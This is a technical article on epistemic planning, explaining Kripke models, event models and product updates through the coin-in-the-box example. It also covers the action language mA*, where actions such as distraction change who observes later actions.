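# Planning actions that change what other agents observe

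## Knowledge, observation and the coin in the box

Epistemic planning is a branch of automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. The goal in ordinary planning is a set of facts, such as a parcel being at home, but in epistemic planning it can also include what agents know or believe about the facts and about one another. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, describes a father who has to fetch a birthday present from the post office and wrap it without his daughter learning that he has it. A planner that tracks only the present, and not what the daughter knows, may well have him wrap it in front of her.

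Whether such a plan works depends on who is watching, which the planner can sometimes change. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2019) opens with an example. Three agents, A, B and C, are in a room with a locked box. The box contains a coin, and nobody knows which side is up. A has the key. An agent must peek into the open box to learn which side is up. Anyone looking at the box at that moment notices the peek and concludes that the peeker now knows, but does not see the coin. An agent can also distract another, who then stops looking at the box, or signal to another, who then starts looking at it. All of this is common knowledge in the room.

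A wants to know which side of the coin is up. She wants B to know that she knows, and she does not want C to find out. In Baral and colleagues' solution, A distracts C, signals to B if B is not already looking, opens the box and peeks.

People see this plan quickly. The paper is about how a program could generate it from the description of the room. The distraction is the awkward step, because it neither shows anyone how the coin lies nor helps open the lock. It also has to come before the peek, though A could open the box first with C watching, since the goal requires only that C miss the peek. In the first version of the paper, Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2015) knew of no automated planner, other than a modelling system called DEMO, that could handle everything in the story.

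### Worlds and links

A program needs a way to represent beliefs before it can plan for them. If the box is already open and we ignore everything except the coin, there are two possible worlds, w1 with the coin heads up and w2 with it tails up. In this example the coin is heads up, so w1 is the actual world. For each agent, an arrow from one world to another means that if the first world were the actual one, the agent would consider the second possible. None of the three agents knows which side of the coin is up, so each has an arrow from w1 to w2, one from w2 to w1, and a loop at each world.

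That drawing is an epistemic state. Formally, it is a pair (M, w), which logicians call a pointed Kripke model. The actual world is w, and M = (W, R, L). W is a set of worlds, R contains a relation R(i) on W for each agent i (the arrows, or links), and the labelling L lists which fluents are true in each world. A fluent is a fact that actions can make true or false, here *heads*.

Belief is then a matter of following links. Papers usually write the belief operator as a B with the agent's name as a subscript. With an agent called B in the room, Bel(i, φ) is easier on the eye:

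(M, w) ⊨ Bel(i, φ) if and only if (M, v) ⊨ φ for every world v to which i has a link from w.

The sign ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true at the world on its left. From w1, agent A has links to w1 and w2. *Heads* is true in w1 and false in w2, so A believes neither *heads* nor ¬*heads*. Kw(i, φ), read "i knows whether φ", abbreviates Bel(i, φ) ∨ Bel(i, ¬φ). At the start, Kw(i, *heads*) is false for A, B and C.

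The same model also handles nested beliefs. The formula Bel(B, ¬Kw(A, heads)) means that B believes A does not know whether the coin shows heads. To check it, we follow B's links from w1 and then A's links from each world they reach. Two worlds are enough to answer every such question, at any depth of nesting. This is also why planners usually keep all agents in one model. Thielscher and Son (2026) explain in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* that a planner then only has to update one structure, action by action, to predict the effects of a sequence of actions.

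A group G has common belief in φ, written CB(G, φ), when everyone in G believes φ, everyone in G believes that everyone in G believes φ, and so on without end. On the drawing, this holds exactly when φ is true in every world reachable from the actual world by one or more links belonging to members of G. In the coin room, all three agents have common belief that nobody knows which side of the coin is up.

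Definitions of common belief differ in where the series starts. Baral and colleagues start with φ itself, so on their definition a group can commonly believe only what is true. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026), the official guideline for the epistemic track of the 2026 International Planning Competition, starts with "everyone believes φ". The second definition is the sensible one for groups that may have been deceived. If two agents are both looking away while A peeks, they share the false belief that nobody knows which side of the coin is up, and the second definition counts this as common belief.

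### Actions as small models

An action can look different to different agents. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, work through cases in which two children exchange information while a third is asleep, pretends to be asleep, or wakes up in the middle. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), the family of logics for changes in knowledge and belief, came to represent actions with the same structure as states. An action has possible events in place of a state's possible worlds, with links showing which events each agent cannot rule out.

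An event model is a tuple (E, Q, pre, post). E is a set of events, and Q(i) is a relation on E for each agent i. A link for i from e to f means that when e happens, i considers it possible that f happened. The precondition pre(e) is a formula that must be true for e to occur. The postcondition post(e, p) is a formula that determines the new value of the fluent p, which is true after e exactly if post(e, p) was true before e. One or more events are designated as the ones that can really take place. Preconditions can mention beliefs, so an action can require, for example, that the agent performing it knows something.

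The product update combines a state with an event model and gives the next state. It pairs worlds with events:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) for which (M, w) ⊨ pre(e).
- Agent i has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when i had a link from w to v in the old state and has a link from e to f in the event model.
- A fluent p is true in (w, e) exactly when (M, w) ⊨ post(e, p).
- The actual world is the pair made of the old actual world and the designated event that occurs there.

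The second line defines what an agent considers possible afterwards by combining what it considered possible before with what it thinks may just have happened.

### One peek, seen three ways

Now A peeks while B watches from across the room and C looks away. Baral and colleagues model this with three events. In event h, A looks and finds heads, so the precondition is *heads* (the box must also be open and A must be looking at it, which both hold here). In event t, A looks and finds tails, so the precondition is ¬*heads*. In event n, nothing happens, and there is no precondition. None of the three events changes a fluent. Both h and t are designated, since which one occurs depends on the coin.

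The links express who notices what:

- A has only a loop at each event. She can tell h from t because she sees the coin.
- B has links both ways between h and t, plus a loop at each event. He sees that A looks and does not see what she finds.
- C's only link from each event leads to n. Whatever really happens, C believes that nothing did.

In the usual terminology, A is a full observer of the peek, B is a partial observer, and C is oblivious. Burigana and Fabiano call an action with all three kinds of agent "quasi-private".

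Two worlds and three events make six pairs. Two of them drop out, because A cannot find tails in w1 or heads in w2. The other four form the new state:

| World after the peek | Coin | A's links lead to | B's links lead to | C's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w1, h), the actual world | heads | (w1, h) | (w1, h), (w2, t) | (w1, n), (w2, n) |
| (w2, t) | tails | (w2, t) | (w1, h), (w2, t) | (w1, n), (w2, n) |
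| (w1, n) | heads | (w1, n), (w2, n) | (w1, n), (w2, n) | (w1, n), (w2, n) |
| (w2, n) | tails | (w1, n), (w2, n) | (w1, n), (w2, n) | (w1, n), (w2, n) |

In the top row, A's only link is a loop at a heads world, so A believes *heads*. B has links to a heads world, (w1, h), and a tails world, (w2, t), so B still does not know how the coin lies. A believes heads in the first and tails in the second, so B believes that A knows whether the coin lies heads up. C's links lead into the bottom two rows, which are an exact copy of the old state, where neither A nor B knows how the coin lies. C therefore believes that everyone's ignorance of the coin is still common belief.

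The updated model has to keep a copy of the old state. The same is true in Baltag and colleagues' example of the sleeping child. Their model has seven worlds before the private conversation and twelve after it, because the seven old worlds remain as the ones the sleeper considers possible. A's and B's beliefs about C also depend on the copy. A's loop at the actual world, followed by C's links, leads to the bottom rows, so A believes that C believes nothing has happened.

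### Why "belief"

Before the peek, all three agents correctly believed that nobody knew which side of the coin was up. C still believes this after the peek, but it is now false. Baral and colleagues point out that if this belief counted as knowledge, C would have false knowledge. They therefore formalise belief, which can be read as "to the best of my information", though they use the word "knowledge" loosely for both. Baltag and colleagues face the same problem with their sleeper, who after her nap should "know", or more accurately believe, something that is no longer true.

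In the drawing, C has no loop at the actual world, so C does not consider the real situation possible. S5, a logic of knowledge, rules this out because it requires every agent's links to form an equivalence relation. Such a relation includes a loop at every world, which guarantees that whatever an agent knows is true. KD45, the usual counterpart for belief, drops this guarantee but still requires that an agent's beliefs be consistent and that the agent be aware of what it believes and does not believe. After the peek, C's links satisfy KD45 but not S5.

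The choice matters for modelling deception. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, used only equivalence relations, for simplicity. One of their examples is the Sally-Ann test from developmental psychology, in which Sally leaves the room and Ann moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box. Because the links run both ways, Sally comes back unsure where the marble is. That is reasonable if everybody knew that Ann might move it, as Bolander and Andersen assume. A Sally who suspects nothing and looks in the basket requires a one-way link from "Ann moves the marble" to "nothing happens", like C's link from h to n. Bolander's later introduction uses one-way links for private phone calls, which people outside the call do not even consider possible.

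Interpreting the formulas as belief also weakens the condition on A, because Kw(A, heads) is then true even if A is firmly convinced of the wrong side. This doesn't matter in the coin story, where peeking never misleads. With faulty sensors, the goal would also have to require that A's belief be correct.

### The planning problem

With states and actions in place, the definition of an epistemic planning problem is short. It consists of an initial epistemic state s₀, a finite set of actions (event models with their designated events) and a goal formula φ, which may contain belief operators. An action is applicable in a state if one of its designated events has a true precondition in the actual world. A plan, or solution, is a finite sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ such that each is applicable when its turn comes and

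s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ ⊨ φ,

where ⊗ is the product update. Apart from what counts as a state and an action, this is the definition of classical planning.

A's goal can be written as

Kw(A, heads) ∧ Bel(B, Kw(A, heads)) ∧ ¬Bel(C, Kw(A, heads)).

The state in the table satisfies it. The last part requires only that C not be convinced that A knows, so it would still hold if C half noticed something and now suspected A. Baltag and colleagues describe such a case, in which a child feigning sleep thinks she hears whispering. If A wants C to be free of suspicion, the goal should contain Bel(C, ¬Kw(A, heads)). The peek in the table achieves this stronger goal too, but another plan might achieve only the weaker one, and a planner given the weaker goal could return that plan.

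The calculation so far takes the view of an outsider who can see the coin, but A has to make the plan, and she cannot see it. Bolander therefore marks every world that the planning agent cannot rule out as possibly actual, and requires the goal to hold in all of them. For A, these worlds are w1 and w2. After the peek, the marked worlds are (w1, h) and (w2, t). The goal holds in both, so A can be sure in advance that the plan works. No link for A connects the two, so she already knows that the peek will tell her which side is up, although she cannot yet say which side it will be. Bolander calls this plan-time uncertainty, as opposed to the run-time uncertainty that remains after the plan has been carried out.

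A classical planning problem with n fluents has at most 2ⁿ states, so a search eventually runs out of new ones, whereas product updates can produce new epistemic states without end. Bolander reports that it is undecidable in general whether a plan exists, even with two agents and actions that change no facts. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) treats the case where preconditions contain no beliefs about beliefs.

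### Changing beliefs now and changing what an agent will notice

When A peeks into the box, A learns which side of the coin is facing up, and B learns that A knows. Distracting C changes whether C is looking at the box, but it does not change anyone's beliefs about the coin or about who knows which side is up. The distraction is useful only because C will not notice what A does next.

If A peeks while C is still looking, C's links in the event model are the same as B's, and after the update C has links to (w1, h) and (w2, t). A knows the coin in both, so C believes that A knows, and the goal fails. Distracting C after the peek does not help, because it changes where C is looking but not what C believes. B and C can each be watching or not, so the peek has four versions. A's own action is the same in all four, but she achieves her goal only when B is watching and C is not.

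Baral and colleagues distinguish between actions that change the world, actions that change what agents know (peeking, or announcing how the coin lies), actions that manipulate the beliefs of others (such as peeking while they watch), and actions that change what agents will be able to observe. They add that the last two types have no counterpart in single-agent planning.

The definitions above do not connect the distraction to the peek. C's links in the event model led to n because the modeller knew that C was looking away and drew them that way. A planner given this event model as a ready-made action called "peek" can use it even while C is staring at the box, so it has no reason to distract anyone. The plan needs the distraction only if C's links depend on whether C is looking when the peek happens. Baral and colleagues designed the action language mA* to supply that dependence, and they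 argue that DEL has no comparable way to do so.

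## Writing down who observes an action so that other actions can change it

mA* is an action language, a notation in which a modeller describes actions in short, English-like statements such as "opening causes the box to be open". Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz designed an influential early example for a single agent in 1993. With one agent and no announcements, mA* is equivalent to an existing single-agent language with sensing. Its new part is a set of statements about who observes each action.

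Pontelli, Son and colleagues introduced a forerunner of the language, called m, in *Answer set programming and planning with knowledge and world-altering actions*. A 2010 version let the modeller state who observes an action, but this was fixed, so distracting C would have made no difference. In 2012, *An Action Language for Reasoning about Beliefs in Multi-Agent Domains*, by Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, let awareness change and called the language mA+. Gelfond's 2018 dissertation, *Representing and Reasoning about Dynamic Multi-Agent Domains*, is about this approach. By 2019 the language had its present name and a way to repair some false beliefs, and Baral and colleagues published the article in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2022.

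### Describing the room

A modeller starts by choosing fluents. For the coin room these are *heads*, *opened*, has_key(x) and looking(x), where x can be any of the three agents. The last is a perspective fluent, meaning it helps determine who observes later actions. It is otherwise an ordinary fluent, so agents can be wrong about it and actions can change it.

Each action in mA* belongs to exactly one of three kinds. World-altering actions, such as opening the box, change fluents. Distracting C is also world-altering, because it makes looking(C) false. Sensing actions reveal the value of a fluent. Announcements tell the listeners that something about the facts is true, and the listeners always believe it. Agents in mA* never lie or misperceive.

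In the 2019 version, Baral and colleagues give the coin room these rules, where x performs the action and y is another agent:

| Action by x | Executable if | Effect | Full observers | Partial observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | x has the key | the box is open | x, and any y who is looking | none |
| peek | the box is open and x is looking | reveals which side is up | x | any y who is looking |
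| distract(y) | x and y are both looking | y is not looking | x and y | none |
| signal(y) | x is looking and y is not | y is looking | x and y | none |
| shout_tail | the coin is tails up and x believes it | announces tails | everyone | none |

In the notation of mA*, the row for peeking, with A as the peeker and C as the bystander, becomes:

- executable peek⟨A⟩ if opened, looking(A)
- peek⟨A⟩ determines heads
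- A observes peek⟨A⟩
- C aware_of peek⟨A⟩ if looking(C)

An "observes" statement makes an agent a full observer, and an "aware_of" statement makes it a partial observer. An agent is oblivious if no "observes" or "aware_of" condition is true for it, so there is no separate statement for oblivious agents.

The rules for distracting and the rules for peeking do not mention each other. They are connected only because C's awareness of the peek depends on looking(C), which the distraction makes false. A planner can find that connection by itself, just as an ordinary planner finds that it must unlock a door before walking through it.

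The table also shows that distracting C would not stop C from hearing A call out "tails", because everyone hears a shout whether or not they are looking. To let A talk to others without C hearing, a modeller needs another perspective fluent, such as listening(C), and an action that changes it.

Conditions for observing an action may mention only facts, whereas conditions for executing an action and for its effects may also mention beliefs, as the rule for shouting does. A modeller therefore cannot write "C notices the peek if C suspects A". The nearest substitute is to add a fluent such as suspicious(C) and decide which actions make it true, but nothing would then guarantee that the fluent matches what C believes about A.

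In the example, the agents initially commonly believe that only A has the key, that the box is closed, that everyone is looking at it and that nobody knows which side of the coin is up. There are therefore two possible initial states, one for each side of the coin, and a plan has to work from both. An arbitrary set of initial statements could allow infinitely many initial states. Baral and colleagues therefore single out descriptions that make it common belief what each agent does and does not know about the facts. These descriptions have only finitely many initial states that differ in any belief.

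### From a state to an event model

Suppose an agent now performs action a in the state (M, w). If the executability condition of a is false in the actual world w, there is no next state and the plan fails. Otherwise the observability statements sort the agents into three groups:

- F = all agents i with a statement "i observes a if φ" such that (M, w) ⊨ φ
- P = all agents i with a statement "i aware_of a if φ" such that (M, w) ⊨ φ
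- O = everybody else

The triple (F, P, O) is the frame of reference of this occurrence of a. The modeller must ensure that no agent can be in both F and P. Each state and action then determine exactly one frame.

The frame then fills in a template. A world-altering action has two events, e, in which the action happens, and n, in which nothing does. A sensing action has three, which for the peek are the events h, t and n from before. The links depend only on the group an agent is in:

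| Group | World-altering action | Sensing action or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Full observers | a loop at e and at n | a loop at h, t and n |
| Partial observers | not allowed | the same loops, and links both ways between h and t |
| Oblivious agents | from e and from n to n | from h, t and n to n |

The precondition of e is the action's executability condition, and h, t and n have the same preconditions as in the earlier example. Announcements use the same three events as sensing, with the announced formula in place of *heads*. However, only the event in which the formula is true is designated, because announcements are truthful.

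The effects of e follow from the "causes" statements. A fluent p is true after e exactly if

Ψ⁺(p) ∨ (p ∧ ¬Ψ⁻(p)),

where Ψ⁺(p) is the disjunction of all conditions under which the action causes p, and Ψ⁻(p) the disjunction of those under which it causes ¬p. In words, p is true afterwards if the action made it true, or if it was true already and the action did not make it false. The modeller therefore never has to list what stays the same.

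The product update then computes the resulting state. For a peek with the frame ({A}, {B}, {C}), the template yields the same event model as in the earlier example, but nobody had to know in advance that C would be looking away.

The precondition of e includes the executability condition, so observers of an action also learn that the action was possible. If B had not known who held the key, he would learn that A had it by seeing A open the box.

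### Moving agents between groups

Baral and colleagues call distracting and signalling reference-setting actions. For the update they are world-altering actions like any other. What sets them apart is their effect on the frames of actions that come later. If the box is open and A is about to peek, the frame of the peek changes as follows:

| Situation | Full observers | Partial observers | Oblivious agents |
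|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is looking | A | B and C | nobody |
| The same, after A distracts C | A | B | C |
| B and C are both looking away | A | nobody | B and C |
| The same, after A signals to B | A | B | C |

For a peek by x, signal(y) moves y from the oblivious agents to the partial observers, and distract(y) moves y back. The same distraction makes C miss more when A opens the box, because a bystander who is looking is a full observer of the opening, so C goes from full observer to oblivious. Distraction doesn't affect who observes a shout.

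Distracting A would instead stop her from peeking at all, because an agent has to be looking in order to peek. This domain uses the fluent looking(x) for several purposes. An agent can face the box without paying attention to the people around it, and a modeller who wanted to represent that distinction would need more fluents.

Distracting and signalling also have their own frames. Only the distracting agent and the agent it distracts observe the distraction, so B can miss it even while looking at the box.

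### The plan, step by step

Now let everyone be looking at the start, and let the coin be heads up. A distracts C, opens the box and peeks. The product updates give these frames and numbers of worlds:

| Step | Full observers | Partial observers | Oblivious agents | Worlds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 2 |
| A distracts C | A and C | nobody | B | 4 |
| A opens the box | A and B | nobody | C | 8 |
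| A peeks | A | B | C | 12 |

The distraction is possible because A and C are both looking. Each of the two old worlds combines with both events, which gives two worlds where C has looked away and two where nothing has happened. B's links all lead to the worlds where nothing has happened.

When A opens the box, looking(B) is true in the actual world and looking(C) is false, so B is a full observer and C is oblivious. A has the key in all four worlds, so each world again combines with both events. The box is open in four of the resulting eight worlds.

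The peek adds four worlds instead of doubling the model again, because it needs an open box. All eight worlds combine with the event in which nothing happens. The four with an open box also combine with a look, two with h and two with t, for a total of 8 + 4 = 12 worlds.

Five of the twelve are out of reach from the actual world, however long a chain of links we follow. In four of these the box is open but A has not peeked. Nobody has such a world in mind, since the only agent who missed the peek also missed the opening. In the fifth, C is looking away and A has peeked and found tails. A planner can delete all five without changing any belief. Seven worlds remain:

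| World | Coin | C | Box | A's links lead to | B's links lead to | C's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, the actual world | heads | looking away | open | v1 | v2, v3 | v4, v5 |
| v2 | heads | looking | open | v2 | v2, v3 | v6, v7 |
| v3 | tails | looking | open | v3 | v2, v3 | v6, v7 |
| v4 | heads | looking away | closed | v4, v5 | v6, v7 | v4, v5 |
| v5 | tails | looking away | closed | v4, v5 | v6, v7 | v4, v5 |
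| v6 | heads | looking | closed | v6, v7 | v6, v7 | v6, v7 |
| v7 | tails | looking | closed | v6, v7 | v6, v7 | v6, v7 |

No two of them agree on all the fluents, so the model cannot be made any smaller.

The table shows that A achieves her three goals. Her only link from v1 is a loop, and v1 is a heads world, so she knows which side is up. B's links lead to v2 and v3. A knows which side is up in both, but it is heads in one and tails in the other, so B does not know which side is up but believes that A does. C's links lead to v4 and v5, where A has links to both a heads world and a tails world. C therefore believes that A does not know, which is stronger than A's goal required.

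If the coin is tails up, the calculation is the same with heads and tails exchanged, so the plan works from both initial states.

A could instead open the box first, while everyone is watching, and distract C just before the peek. This also produces twelve worlds, seven of them reachable, and achieves all three goals. C then knows that the box is open and still believes that nobody has looked inside.

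### What the frame guarantees

The beliefs in the coin room follow a general pattern, which Baral and colleagues state in three theorems, one for each kind of action. After a world-altering action, a full observer believes that an effect has occurred if it believed beforehand that the condition for that effect was true. An oblivious agent's beliefs stay the same, at any depth of nesting. Full observers' beliefs about what the oblivious agents believe also stay the same. Baral and colleagues point out that this is useful for deception, since an agent who wants others to be wrong about a fact only has to change the fact in secret.

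After a sensing action, the full observers have common belief in the true value of the sensed fluent. The partial observers have common belief that the full observers either commonly believe the fluent to be true or commonly believe it to be false. Oblivious agents again keep their old beliefs. This needs qualifying if a full observer starts out wrong about the fluent, because mA* corrects that belief in the old model, and the oblivious agents get their copy from that model. A has no false belief about the coin. The theorem for announcements is similar.

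If A peeks with the frame ({A}, {B}, {C}), she learns the side, B believes that she knows it, and C's beliefs don't change. All three goals then hold, as long as C did not already think that A knew. The planner therefore only has to find a state where A can peek and the frame has this form. If everyone is looking at first, A can reach that state by distracting C and opening the box.

### The signal in the original story

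The plan in the original story also contains a signal to B, in case B is not already looking. The worked example in the 2019 version includes the signal even though everyone is looking at the start. This plan fails under the rules of the domain, because signalling to B requires that B is not looking. There is therefore no next state after the second step, and a plan that fails this way achieves no goal. The example nevertheless continues past this point and ends with 32 worlds, because it doubles the model at every step and even lets A peek in worlds where the box is closed. A margin note says the passage needs rewriting.

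If B is looking away at the start, and everyone knows it, A needs to signal to B and can do so. Distracting C, signalling to B, opening the box and peeking then result in 4, 8, 16 and 24 worlds respectively. Only seven of the 24 are reachable, as in the shorter plan.

The order of the steps matters more in this case. Suppose A opens the box before she signals to B. B misses the opening and believes that the box is closed. The signal makes looking(B) true, but this only affects what he notices afterwards. When A peeks, B is a partial observer, but the box is closed in every world he considers possible, so a peek is impossible in all of them. The product update therefore leaves him with no links. By the definition of belief, he now believes every formula, including both that A knows the side and that she does not. All three goals are formally true, so a planner could return this plan. Adding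 ¬Bel(B, ⊥) to the goal, where ⊥ is a formula that is always false, would rule out the plan.

The story also contains a condition, but a plan in mA* is a fixed sequence of actions, and Baral and colleagues leave conditional plans for later work. If A does not know whether B is looking, no fixed sequence is sure to work, because a plan without the signal fails if B is looking away and a plan with it fails if he is already looking. The modeller can avoid this by dropping the requirement that B be looking away when A signals. Signalling would then have no effect if B was already looking, so A could signal without knowing whether he was.

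### Groups, channels and a prisoner

The appendix to the 2019 version applies the same method to other ways an agent can start or stop observing an action. If agent Y joins agent X's group, Y becomes a full observer of everything X does. If Y leaves the group, Y becomes oblivious to X's actions. Y can also separate from the group and watch X from a distance, as a partial observer. The perspective fluents record whether Y is a member or an observer of the group. The modeller can also require that Y be invited before joining.

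As written, these rules fail when Y separates and later rejoins. Separating makes Y an observer of the group, and joining does not undo this. Y is then both a member and an observer, so it is both a full and a partial observer of what X does, which mA* forbids. Having joining end Y's status as an observer would fix this. *A New Semantics for Action Language mA∗* (Pham, Izmirlioglu and colleagues, 2023) is stricter and does not let an agent have both kinds of statement for the same action under any conditions. Watching from a distance makes sense only for sensing and announcements, because world-altering actions have no partial observers.

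In another example, A wants to read a file on C's computer. She distracts C, gets access to the file and finds that it is encrypted, so she needs B's help. She opens a private channel to B, which makes the fluent linked(A, B) true, so B is a full observer when she reads the file. They learn whether an attack on A's organisation will take place tomorrow, then close the channel to leave no trace. Unless distracted, C would notice the channel, the reading and any warning about the attack. The plan thus changes the frame so that B observes more and C observes less.

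The prisoner's rescue also involves a distraction, but there it is an ordinary precondition. C guards the prisoner D. A has to distract C and then trigger a release on C's computer, after which D can escape. The rules allow the rescue only if C is distracted, and the outcome of the escape depends directly on the same fluent, so D goes free if C is distracted at that point and dies otherwise. A planner that doesn't represent beliefs would therefore also find the distraction. In the coin room, the rules allow A to peek while C is watching, and only the goal about C's beliefs gives her a reason not to.

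The rescue is also missing the rule "executable escape⟨D⟩ if released(D)". The release makes the fluent released(D) true, but the escape doesn't require it, so D can walk out as soon as C is distracted. A planner looking for the shortest plan would skip the rescue.

### Who notices the distraction

Most of these choices concern what an agent can perceive, which the modeller states in mA* without any check. Even the agent who acts needs an "observes" statement. In an example in the appendix with two agents and a light switch, A is blind and only B observes the switch being flipped, whoever flips it. This is meant to express that A cannot see the light. By the theorem on world-altering actions, however, A keeps all her old beliefs when she flips the switch. If she knew that the light was on, she still believes it is on after switching it off herself. The example needs a category for agents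 who notice an action but not its result, and mA* has none for world-altering actions.

Whether an agent observes an action can also depend on a convention. In one example, A and B have agreed that A will raise her hand if the coin is heads up. The modeller treats the raised hand as an announcement, which B observes if he is looking. C does not know the code, so C is oblivious even if C sees the hand go up. Being oblivious in mA* therefore concerns the information an action carries, not just the visible movement.

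In the coin room, the choice of who observes the distraction has the largest consequences. Under the rules in the table, only A and C observe it. The appendix suggests pulling a fire alarm to distract someone, which everybody in the building would notice. Suppose we add the statement "B observes distract(C)⟨A⟩ if looking(B)". The three-step plan still produces 2, 4, 8 and 12 worlds, but now only four of the twelve are reachable (v1, v4, v5 and a tails version of v1). These four have the same structure as the four worlds in the earlier peek example, where everyone but C knew that C was looking away. All three goals still hold.

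One could also remove C from the observers of the distraction. C would then look away but still believe that C is looking at the box. This may be a suitable model if the distraction is a daydream, but is unlikely to be if it is a fire alarm.

A modeller who cares only about A's three goals can choose any of these versions, but they differ in what B believes about C. If B misses the distraction, he believes both that C is looking at the box and that C believes it is still closed. Pham and colleagues trace this kind of result to an assumption in the event models of mA\* that full observers know who else is observing. They add that the 2022 article contains a warning to designers to take great care on this point. Their semantics drops the assumption, and Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues (2024), in *Action Language mA\*, with Higher-Order Action Observability*, propose another semantics that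 treats observability agent by agent.

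## Whether standard event models can express the same plan

mA* turns every step of the plan into an event model and a product update, and it takes both from DEL. Baral and colleagues nevertheless argue that DEL cannot supply the plan. In mA*, they write, performing one action can change who fully observes, partially observes or misses the next one, and "This is not possible in DEL." Their next sentence is milder. There, planning to manipulate what others observe "cannot be done in straightforward manner in DEL".

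If the strong claim is true, no planner that works with standard event models can find the distraction. If only the mild claim is true, such a planner can find it, and the remaining question is how much extra work that takes.

### Why two peeks look unrelated

In most DEL papers the modeller draws the links by hand, which fixes who is watching. Baral and colleagues give an example in which A peeks while B watches and C looks away. A then signals to C and peeks again. In mA* both peeks are the same action, and the signal changes its frame of reference, whereas in DEL the peeks are two event models. Neither model derives from the other, and nothing in the second refers to the signal. Baral and colleagues accept that a DEL state can contain fluents such as looking(C), but object that DEL does not use them to determine who observes an action. They made a similar objection in the 2015 version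 of the paper, writing that DEL research had not explored the link between the state of the world and what agents observe.

They connect the problem to a distinction that Andreas Herzig drew at a 2017 seminar on epistemic planning, between action types and action tokens. An action type is something an agent can decide to do, such as peeking into the box. A token is one occurrence of it, with particular people watching. Agent A decides to peek, but the event model describes a peek that B sees and C misses. Baral and colleagues give the example of an announcement. A has seen the coin and calls out "heads", and only attentive agents hear her. Every combination of attentive and inattentive listeners needs its own event model, so the number of models grows exponentially with the number of agents.

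### One copy of the peek for each pattern of looking

Nothing prevents a modeller from writing down all the tokens and attaching to each one the circumstances in which it is the right one. For a peek by A there are four:

| Copy | Usable if | B's links from h and t lead to | C's links from h and t lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| peek-BC | B and C are looking | h and t | h and t |
| peek-B | B is looking, C is not | h and t | n |
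| peek-C | C is looking, B is not | n | h and t |
| peek-none | neither is looking | n | n |

As before, A finds heads in event h and tails in event t, and nothing happens in event n. Every copy also requires that the box is open and A is looking. Opening the box needs four copies as well, because who is looking matters there too. Distracting C needs only one event model, since A and C always observe it and B never does. Its postcondition makes looking(C) false.

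A planner can now find the plan. Everyone is looking at the start, so if A opens the box and peeks straight away, the only usable copy is peek-BC, and C learns that A knows. Distracting C first makes peek-B the usable copy instead, and peeking then achieves the goal. In Baral and colleagues' example, the signal between the two peeks likewise changes the copy A has to use, from peek-B to peek-BC.

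Putting the condition "B is looking, C is not" in the preconditions of h and t does not work in this room. B misses the distraction, so C is still looking in every world that B considers possible. The problem arises as soon as A opens the box, because an event that can occur only when C is looking away cannot occur in any of B's worlds. B then has no links, as when A signalled to him too late, so the goals about him are true only because he believes everything.

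The modeller can avoid this by testing the condition in the actual world only. For peek-B, this takes two additional events, h\* and t\*, which have the same outgoing links as h and t but no incoming links. They are the designated events, and only their preconditions mention who is looking. Since h and h\* have the same outgoing links and change no fluents, the worlds (w, h) and (w, h\*) satisfy the same formulas. The opening needs one such extra event in each copy. With these additions, the copies produce the same beliefs as mA\*, at any depth of nesting, as long as there are no false beliefs for mA\* to repair first.

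Standard event models can express a plan in which one action changes who observes the next, and a program could generate the copies from the observability statements of mA*.

Expressing the plan with standard event models requires a separate model for each pattern of who is watching. If one of n agents peeks and each of the others either watches or does not, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns, which is 4 for three agents, 512 for ten and 524,288 for twenty. If any agent may be the one who peeks, the number is n times as large, or 12 for the three agents in the coin room. Baral and colleagues list only three cases for A's peek, but their middle case, in which either B or C is looking but not both, covers two event models.

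The copies enlarge the description that the planner has to store and check, but they do not give it more actions to try at each step. The patterns exclude one another, so at most one copy of A's peek is applicable in any state, just as at most one peek is applicable in mA*.

Two other objections by Baral and colleagues are weaker. The first is that searching for an event model that leads to the goal is hopeless because there are infinitely many event models. But an epistemic planning problem comes with a finite list of actions, and the planner searches only through sequences of those. The second is that nobody can execute an event model, since it is unclear what executing a link would mean. But nobody has to execute the links. A looks into the box in all four copies, and the planner uses the links to predict how the others will interpret that action.

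### When A cannot tell who is looking

The copies fail in a different situation. Suppose the box is open, C is wearing dark glasses, and A cannot tell whether C is looking. A now wants only to know which side of the coin is up and does not care what anyone else finds out, so she should peek.

A plan has to work from all four worlds that A cannot rule out, since the coin can be heads or tails up and C can be looking or not. If B is looking, peek-BC is applicable in two of these worlds and peek-B in the other two. Neither copy is applicable in all four, so the planner cannot have A look into an open box in front of her. If A had a distraction that worked whether or not C was looking, the plan would have to use it first, just to make one of the copies applicable in all four. mA* avoids this problem because it has only one peek action.

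One could merge the four copies into a single action and make all their designated events available at once. A could then peek, but she would form beliefs she has no grounds for, since looking at the coin doesn't show her whether C is looking from behind the dark glasses. If C is looking, the links of peek-BC apply in every world that A considers possible, so she ends up convinced that C noticed, and if C is not looking, she ends up convinced that C did not notice.

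A better event model covers all patterns and lets the links run between them. It has an h-event and a t-event for each of the four patterns, with the pattern in the precondition, and one event n in which nothing happens. That makes nine events, and the eight in which A peeks are all designated. The links are as follows:

- A has links from each h-event to all four h-events, and from each t-event to all four t-events.
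- If B is looking in an event, he has links from it to all eight peeking events. If he is not, his only link leads to n. The same goes for C.
- At n, everyone has only a loop.

From an event in which C is looking, A's links also lead to events in which C is not looking. The product update then keeps these links in the new state exactly where A already considered it possible that C was not looking. A therefore learns which side of the coin is up but remains unsure whether C noticed.

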